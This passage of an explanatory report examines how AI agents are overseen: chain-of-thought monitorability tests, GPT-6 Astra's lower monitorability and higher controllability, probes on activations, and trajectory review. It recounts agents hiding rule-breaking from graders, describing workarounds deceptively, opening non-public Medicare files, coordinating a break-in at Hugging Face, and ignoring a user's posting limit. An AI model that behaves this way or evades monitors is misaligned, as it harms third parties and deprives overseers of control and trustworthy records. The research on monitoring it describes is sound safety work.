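Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models mention the information they use. The researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

A model can easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning because it can adopt the hinted answer without working anything out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a result from a later benchmark, MonitorBench, that fits this explanation. Monitorability was lower when an inserted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. The paper also cites an evaluation in which the benefit of showing a reader the reasoning varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader also had the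 prompt. A monitorability score therefore depends on the model, the task and the reader.

OpenAI's researchers built a broader set of tests for *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The tests are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
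- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. In the terms used for guardrails:

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

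A monitor can be scored by multiplying the share of cheating it detects by the share of honest work it leaves unflagged. A monitor that detects 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A coin toss scores 0.25. Flagging everything scores zero, whereas F1 can reward indiscriminate flagging.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors generally did better when the model had reasoned at greater length, and that reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading the actions alone. It concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not appreciably reduce monitorability. It also found that a small model given more time to reason could match a larger one given less, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation the small model needs a monitorability tax.

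### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down the results by what the monitor received. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors given both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's monitors are in deployment, also generally did worse on Astra. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra.

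Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty, and more likely to omit the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. In two others the gap remained, and Astra tended to give a reason for its answer that appeared independent of the change OpenAI had made to the task. Wording also mattered on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, where Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code restructuring.

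Some of the differences come from flaws in the tests. OpenAI's staff read individual cases and found that monitors and graders disagreed about which file operation had needed the user's consent. The better score from actions alone is partly real, because Astra's final answers cited the inserted information more often in two of the tests. In other tests, the better score resulted from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

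OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured abilities that could make the reasoning less informative:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

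The first two rows measure controllability, which is how well a model can shape its own chain of thought on request. In one test, the model must solve a problem while alternating capital and small letters in its reasoning. A chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model reached a decision if the model can shape it freely. Only six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated low controllability as reassuring. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models in that study succeeded less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on long chains.

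The third row bears on Schulz's first claim. The minutes refer to how long a problem would take a person, so Astra could solve competition mathematics problems of about half an hour without writing down any reasoning. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and reached a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its researchers had previously predicted a time horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

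Deciding to delete an old branch takes far less than half an hour of thought. An agent built on such a model could go straight from listing the branches to deleting one, with an empty chain of thought. The team then couldn't tell a misreading from a breach, even if the agent wasn't trying to hide anything. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about its overall monitorability.

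OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying that the most worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, and that other tests indicated Astra was better behaved. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The monitor may have missed more cases in Astra's runs, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because serious misbehaviour such as deleting cloud data is usually visible in the actions, where monitors did better on Astra. Missed cases are a greater concern for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

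OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's "ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

### Training pressure on the reasoning text

If the grader in reinforcement learning reads a model's reasoning when it scores an attempt, the model can raise its score by changing what it writes instead of what it does.

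Suppose an agent in training earns 1 point for deleting every old branch, loses half a point if its reasoning mentions breaking the rule to ask first, and earns nothing if it stops to ask.

| What the agent does | Score if the grader reads the reasoning | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule and mentions it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Breaks the rule without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |
| Stops to ask | 0 | 0 |

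When the grader reads the agent's reasoning, training favours breaking a rule without mentioning it. Training still rewards the breach if the grader doesn't read the reasoning, but the agent gains nothing by hiding it, so the developer can discover the problem there and correct the score for the action. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

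For this reason, OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. It is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought affected Astra. Developers can break such a rule by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, criticises Anthropic for doing so more than once. Redwood argues that these incidents also make it harder to tell how well aligned the current models are, because people may no longer see ways the models game their training.

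Hiding the text from graders may not be enough, since training can affect the reasoning indirectly. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so a habit learned in one could spread to the other. A reward for finishing quickly could also shorten the reasoning, although OpenAI has not identified this as a cause in Astra. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten in the models studied in March 2026 but increased it in Astra, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

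### Reasoning that people cannot read

Some model designs could make written reasoning less necessary. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a problem needs more consecutive computation steps than the layers provide, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back. This is why a chain of thought can be informative even when nobody trained the model to explain itself.

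A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token, so it can do more of its reasoning before writing anything. A more radical design would pass the model's internal numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. Researchers call such computation latent reasoning. Agents could also send each other internal numbers instead of written messages, and people would then be unable to read their message logs.

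Opaque serial depth, a measure proposed at Google DeepMind, captures the difference. It is roughly the longest series of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. As a simplified illustration, take a model with 100 layers:

| Design | Consecutive layers without readable text |
|---|---|
| Standard | 100 |
| Runs every layer four times per token | 400 |
| Passes internal numbers forward through 1,000 tokens | 100,000 |

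Astra uses looped Transformers. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent alarmed them more than the effect on Astra, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

Whether the design contributed to Astra's lower monitorability is disputed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the rise in controllability. A LessWrong commentary on the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, expresses doubt that the design is unrelated to the decline in monitorability. OpenAI also found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, an ability that looping could plausibly improve. Outsiders can't settle the question without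 architectural details that OpenAI has not published.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's launch, asks companies for three things. The first is a regular, externally verified report on how much latent reasoning or communication their architectures allow, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure. The second is their evidence on how monitorability varies between designs and training methods. Outside experts would check this evidence, perhaps every six months, against unredacted results and experiments of their own. The third is a policy stating which designs the company considers risky, what tests would show that such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

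The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood wants to include prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily before building products on it. The outside verifiers could rely on employee interviews and a whistleblower channel instead of examining the architecture themselves, to protect trade secrets.

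Redwood acknowledges that the depth measure is incomplete. Agents could exchange parts of their working memory in a way that greatly helps hidden communication but barely increases the depth. Redwood therefore also suggests measuring whether a new method improves a model's ability without written reasoning much more than its overall ability. A change like Astra's jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would call for this comparison.

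Companies are not obliged to publish any of this. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi on an AI policy blog, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable, and will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

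### Probes on internal activations

Another way to obtain evidence about intent is to skip the text and examine the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the common form, which is logistic regression:

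p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

- h is the list of activations at one layer.
- w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Training sets both.
- p is the estimated probability that the property is present.

To train a probe, developers collect examples with and without the property, run the model on them, save the activations, and adjust w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. Training the probe does not change the model. For example, with two activations h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations, which takes very little extra compute because the model has already produced them.

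Probes can detect some risks before the agent acts. Researchers trained them on records of agents using tools and tested them on records left out of the training. The probes classified the risk of a tool call correctly 90.3% of the time with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% of the time with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They were less accurate at classifying whether the call was needed, at 75.3% and 71.4%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases, since a probe that labelled every call "low risk" would be 90% accurate if nine calls in ten were low-risk. The probes may also have relied on evidence already in the text, such as a mention of passwords, which an ordinary monitor could have used too.

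In some tests, activations contained more useful evidence than the chain of thought. In a study of open reasoning models, a simple probe of the activations was better than strong language models reading the chain of thought at predicting whether the final answer would be safe. The probe could predict this before the reasoning model had finished reasoning.

If the extra computation is acceptable, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* recommends adding a question about the property being monitored to the input and then probing the activations. This method needed fewer training examples and worked well on new kinds of data. When computation is more limited, the paper found it better to first convert the activations into more interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder. But in the tool-call tests, probes on raw activations were more accurate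 than probes on such features, so neither kind of probe is reliably better.

For payments-retry, the team would want a probe that detects when an agent knowingly breaks a rule. Training one would be difficult because developers would need labelled examples in which they were certain that the agent had understood the rule. They could create some by instructing a model to break a rule on purpose, but a probe trained on these might learn to detect obedience to that instruction instead. A team would need better tests on agents that broke rules unprompted before it could treat the probe's output as evidence of intent.

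### Closed models and their customers

A probe needs the model's activations, which exist only on the computers that run the model. A team can save them if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but a team that uses a closed model over the internet receives only text, tool calls and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. When AISI used the ordinary user interface to Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

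The provider can run probes on its customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine activations at every token during training, testing and some internal use. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the actions, any available reasoning and the wider sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. When OpenAI launched Astra, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. Anthropic also uses probes, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes as part of a system that blocks attempts to extract harmful answers. In that system, classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and refer only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more.

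Customers can't inspect these probes, choose what they detect or test their error rates on their own tasks. OpenAI's system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It might flag the deletion of payments-retry as destructive. But a team that wanted a probe for its own rule that the agent must ask first would have to persuade the provider to train one, or move the work to a model whose activations the team could read.

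## Reading the record: automated review, human attention and access

After payments-retry disappeared, the team had a reason to open its records because the colleague's tests had failed. Most unwanted actions don't lead to a complaint the next morning, so to find them, a team has to search its stored trajectories without knowing what it is looking for. A company whose agents work all day may add thousands of trajectories every week.

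### From a stored trajectory to a decision

Nobody can read everything, so reviewers usually apply cheap checks to all the trajectories and expensive ones to the few that remain. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks in a week, including the branch clean-up. With invented numbers, the review might go like this:

1. Simple rules filter the trajectories, keeping those with a destructive command, a guardrail's refusal or an unusual statistical score. This leaves 600 tasks. The branch task is among them because it includes a deletion on the shared server.
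2. A language model summarises each remaining trajectory in a paragraph.
3. A model scores each summary, together with the most important log entries, against the company's policy. Eighty tasks score above the threshold.
4. Software groups similar cases. One group contains 22 tasks in which an agent deleted a remote branch after a vague request.
5. A person reads a few full trajectories from each group.
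6. Somebody with the authority to act restores the branches, tells their owners and changes the rule that let the deletions through.

The review could miss the problem in the branch task at several points. If the agent had run a clean-up script, the harness's log would contain no delete command for the filter to match. The summary might read "deleted old branches as requested", which is accurate but omits that one was on the shared server. Grouping is useful because 22 similar deletions suggest a problem with the policy, while a single one looks like a slip. But a reviewer who reads only three of the 22 may miss the most damaging one.

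Reviewers also need to read some of the tasks that the filter dropped, or they won't learn what it misses. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the 9,400 dropped tasks, chosen at random, and finds none harmful. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of harmful tasks among all 9,400 is then about 3%, so even after this tedious work, as many as 280 harmful tasks could remain.

### Action entropy

Statistical signals are the cheapest kind of filter because they need no language model. In June 2026, Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposed several that anyone can calculate from an ordinary trace. The simplest is action entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its work over different types of action:

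H = −Σ p(aᵢ) · log₂ p(aᵢ)

Here p(aᵢ) is the share of the agent's actions that are of type i. Entropy is zero if every action is of the same type, and it is highest when all types are equally common. Take three runs of eight actions each:

| What the agent does | Shares | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the branches, then deletes seven | 1/8, 7/8 | 0.54 bits |
| Lists the branches, then reads the history of seven | 1/8, 7/8 | 0.54 bits |
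| Reads four files, makes two edits, runs the tests, commits | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 bits |

For the first run, the calculation is 0.125 × 3 + 0.875 × 0.193 = 0.54. If most of the company's runs look like the third one, the other two are unusual. One may have destroyed seven people's work and the other changed nothing, but their scores are identical because the formula uses only the shares, not what the actions do.

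An unusual score can also have many innocent causes, such as a new kind of task, a broken tool that the agent keeps retrying or an updated model. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful runs are ten times as likely as the average run to be among the most unusual 1%. Of 10,000 runs, the filter would flag 100, only one of them harmful, and would miss the other nine harmful runs. Arigbabu treats the values only as descriptions that help an engineer decide where to look.

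He defines related measures for the tools an agent uses, its complete sequence of steps and the outcome. Comparing them can be more informative than using any one alone. For instance, an agent that reaches the same result through different steps may just be adapting to circumstances, but if the results vary too, they deserve a closer look. Another measure, information gain, is how much the entropy over the agent's possible answers falls as it gathers evidence, but few agents report the probabilities needed to calculate it.

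The tests so far show little more than that the formulas respond to differences in traces. Most of the data are 72 synthetic runs that Arigbabu built to have different patterns. He also ran a real agent that plans study courses, three times in each of two software frameworks. Both versions had an action entropy of 2.32 bits, which is log₂ 5, because he had recorded both as the same five steps. The score therefore depends heavily on how engineers label events. If they label every command "shell", listing the branches and deleting one count as the same type of action, and the entropy of the branch task is zero.

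### Fifty-four days before anybody noticed

The delay between recording an action and noticing it can be long even at a company that builds agents. On 18 June 2026, which was already 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregated statistics rather than patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, which places the incident in a training exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament:

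| Australian date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
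| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its records were evidently detailed enough to show what the agent had done, since its email described the files the agent had read and a small test file it had created. But nobody had noticed the run for almost eight weeks.

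The Australian government, which owns the portal, also failed to detect the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed it. He also criticised OpenAI for taking until September to notify the government. OpenAI's security team had already documented the case, so recording and analysis did not cause that part of the delay. The notification email then sat for a day and a half in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

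OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. That conclusion is only as reliable as the record of the run. The government began its own forensic investigation. Investigators would need the portal's logs to find out whether anyone else had used the same weakness in the portal, since OpenAI's records can't show that.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

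In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards reduced. Because the agents were being tested on attacking software, the incident is weak evidence about agents doing office work in deployment, but it is much better evidence about how hard a large record is to read.

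Again, nobody learned of the problem from the agents' transcripts in time. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI did not notice the break-in until well after the threat was over, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An earlier warning had come on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on an internal server that supplies software packages. The outage led to a security investigation. OpenAI then replaced the server with a fresh copy, which it says erased the messages that agents had been leaving for one another on the old one.

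OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to examine what remained. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had two main sources. One was a copy of the part of the new server that the agents had used as a message board. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

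The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later added nearly 1,200 that mentioned the message board's address, some already in the first set. The new material led Wijk and colleagues to expand and revise their report substantially.

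The investigators then checked the data for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so the data covered slightly over 90% of that activity. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time.

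They traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. They could not have seen this in any single transcript.

OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. A log of actions alone would probably have fitted either explanation.

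### AI analysts and what the records left open

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents managed other agents and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The computing would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, but OpenAI provided it free.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent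 review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they could not be confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, though different models can miss the same problems.

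Several questions remained open after all this work:

- The investigators could not rule out that somebody or something had altered some of the entries before they received them.
- They could not run new tests on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well the safeguards had worked. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions.

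OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited it to roughly the week of the break-in. As Fortune (2026) points out, this left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI's willingness to share unredacted transcripts. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings. OpenAI chose CrowdStrike, as it had chosen METR and Redwood.

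On 28 July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Its proposal included the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on the review the next day, and their agreement excluded both questions, among others.

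### Reading a trajectory while it is still growing

Both incidents came to light after the agents had stopped. A monitor can also read a trajectory while the agent is still working, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that does. The company had let some staff use a model that can work alone for days. Its existing checks looked at single actions, but the model took series of steps that each looked acceptable and together led to results nobody would have approved. In one run, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model published them there.

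OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory for signs that the model is disregarding a user's limit or a safety rule. If the monitor finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and decides whether to continue. OpenAI had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained the model to remember them better. A monitor that still has access to the first instruction can help with the same problem. If a programmer tells an agent in the morning not to touch the shared server, that instruction still applies to a deletion the agent proposes six hours later.

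To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives no numbers. On false positives, it says only that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, though a user with other work running on the machine might have rated one of these misses as more serious. In that case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and failed only because the command timed out.

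OpenAI reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored access. This result covers supervised use by its own staff, but not evaluations like the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face a week before the post appeared.

### The oversight fallacy

The monitor leaves the hard decision to the user, who has to work out what the agent has been doing for the past several hours and whether it matters. In July 2026, the non-profit research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of whether people can do this. The study draws on interviews with people who build and use agents, but mainly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The laboratory's staff give agents a task under fixed conditions, then examine the results and logs to find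 out how the agents worked.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's data and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. Staff discovered the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

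This review after the fact, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing, is necessary but laborious. They cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading. Passi and Singh advise against asking the agent to explain itself instead, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

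Live monitoring adds time pressure. Passi and Singh argue that builders tend to display whatever the system can easily produce, such as a scrolling log, but users need a few signs that something is going wrong. A researcher at the laboratory showed them an example. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a chart of the two front legs should show two waves that rise and fall in turn. If it doesn't, a biologist can see at once that something is wrong with the analysis. But the chart doesn't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the chart still looks right. For branches, a comparable sign might be a short list of everything the agent is about to change outside the programmer's own machine.

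Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory's staff disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. With short instructions, the agent had to make its own assumptions, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. Detailed instructions used more computation and required scientists to do much of the thinking in advance. A programmer has the same difficulty with the branch task. The instruction "Delete only local branches, and ask about the rest" would have saved payments-retry, but a programmer would have to know about the danger already to think of writing it.

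Passi and Singh's case against relying on a "human in the loop" follows from these difficulties. They argue that oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it does, controlling it, and intervening when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, but builders mostly provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. A user who can't tell when to press the pause button is only nominally in charge. Better agents won't necessarily help, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, as users who approve nearly every request already show.

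The user may still get the blame. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a failure that others caused, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The programmer who approved deleting payments-retry could be held responsible in this way, even if the approval request didn't mention that the branch was on the shared server.

They want to keep people involved in oversight. They want builders to make each part of a result easy to trace back to the steps that produced it. They want the organisations that use agents to decide who may stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand a rerun, and to give those people time and training. They also recommend that organisations make access to logs, independent assessment and rules on data retention conditions of adopting an agent.

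The study provides good evidence of these failures and how they escape notice, but it doesn't report error rates or test whether its recommendations would help. The evidence on live monitoring is the weakest, because the laboratory examines its agents' work afterwards and the leg chart was not part of a monitoring system. The advice on contracts also doesn't cover the Medicare case, because Services Australia had not adopted OpenAI's agent and so had no contract in which to demand access to the logs.

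### The cost of keeping and reading everything

Storing complete records costs little, at least for a company of moderate size, although cost is a common objection to keeping them. If 50 programmers each give an agent 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, that makes 250,000 tasks a year. The cost estimate uses Joos and Pradel's figure for the number of system calls in an ordinary bug fix, and the other quantities are assumptions.

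| What the company keeps | Assumption for one task | Per task | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new text, including reasoning and tool results | 50,000 tokens of 4 bytes | 0.2 MB | 0.05 TB |
| The full input to every model call | 100 calls of 25,000 tokens on average | 10 MB | 2.5 TB |
| System calls and network requests | 28,000 events of 300 bytes | 8.4 MB | 2.1 TB |
| Screenshots | 100 images of 500 kB | 50 MB | 12.5 TB |
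| Total | | 68.6 MB | 17.2 TB |

Keeping a year's records for another year would cost about $4,700, assuming a price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month. Compression would reduce this considerably because, for example, the inputs to the model calls mostly repeat one another.

Reading costs far more. The new text for one task comes to about 37,500 words, which takes two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading the text for every task would take the company about 625,000 hours a year, or some 350 full-time reviewers for 50 programmers. A language model that charges $1 per million tokens could read it all once for $12,500, although a single pass is much less thorough than the Hugging Face investigation. At that investigation's rate of about $300 per transcript, the review would cost $75 million, but those transcripts were far longer.

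A company can therefore afford to record nearly everything, have a model skim the text and ask people to read a tiny fraction. Two reviewers who each read for 1,000 hours a year can together cover 800 of the 250,000 tasks, or about 0.3%.

### Developer, deployer, user, auditor and regulator

Someone also has to own a radical record, and the candidates differ in their access to it and their reasons for reading it. In the table, the developer is the company that makes and runs the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use.

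| Who | What they can see | Why they would read it | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model calls from all customers, including any hidden reasoning | To find faults that recur across customers | It may be investigating its own product |
| Deployer | The harness's log and its own servers' logs | To protect its systems and enforce its policy | It would also be watching its employees |
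| User | Their own sessions | They know what they meant by the request | They have little time, and the mistake may be theirs |
| Auditor | Whatever the others hand over | To give an independent judgement | The audited company may set the scope |
| Regulator | Incident reports, and logs it can demand | To protect people outside the company | It usually learns of problems late |

For payments-retry, the deployer is in the best position, because it can combine the agent's log with the server's record of the nightly tests. The developer would have only the agent's log, but only the developer could notice that agents at hundreds of companies were making the same mistake with remote branches. The table doesn't include the colleague or anyone else harmed by an agent they don't use.

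*Visibility into AI Agents* favours collecting records through deployers, the companies that run agents for their users, because they already handle an agent's inputs and outputs. This doesn't work when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. For those cases, the paper suggests that cloud providers could look into unusually large uses of computing power, or that a bank could refuse an agent unless it comes with proof of logging and monitoring. It considers this kind of oversight much harder, and people who want to misuse an agent have no reason to keep honest records of it.

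### Privacy, power and limits on the record

A complete record of an agent's work is also a detailed record of the person it works for. An agent that handles somebody's email, payments and medical appointments leaves a log of all three. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that whoever collects such information could use it for excessive surveillance or sell it. An employer could use a coding agent's log to see every question a programmer asked and how long each task took.

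The paper's second objection concerns market power. If banks and other services accepted only agents from approved companies, users might have to choose from a few large providers, whose agents may not serve them best. Requiring every agent to keep an expensive record could have the same effect, since large companies can more easily afford it.

The paper offers two partial answers. Governments or companies could require records only in high-stakes areas such as finance and law. They could also collect less detail, such as by recording that an agent used a certain tool but not what it sent or received. Both make the record less complete than radical observability requires. A log containing only "used the git tool at 14:05" would protect the programmer's privacy, but it would not help anyone find payments-retry.

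Three other measures keep more of the record's value:

- With tiered access, different people can see different amounts. The deployer's reviewers might see only summaries and open a full trajectory after recording a reason, while the colleague could see just the entries about her branch. OpenAI did something similar when it let outside researchers read unredacted transcripts in its offices but limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.
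- With redaction, software removes passwords, names and personal details before anybody reads the log. It can also remove the evidence. If the branch listing no longer contains the colleague's name, a reviewer can't tell that the branch belonged to somebody else.
- With limited retention, the company deletes records after a set time. This reduces what an employer or a thief can get, but some harm comes to light slowly. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the Medicare run would have been gone before the August review.

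A company could keep full trajectories for a few months, keep only the tool calls and approvals for longer, and exempt anything under investigation from deletion. It also needs to log access to these records, preferably in a tamper-evident way, so that employees can find out who has read their sessions.

The record helps only if someone acts on what it contains. *Visibility into AI Agents* made this point in 2024, when agents could do little more than search the web and create calendar entries, and warned that delays in using the information could be harmful.

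### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) makes some of these choices legal duties, but only for systems classed as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in regulated products such as machinery. A coding agent that tidies branches would not normally count as high-risk. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is its provider.

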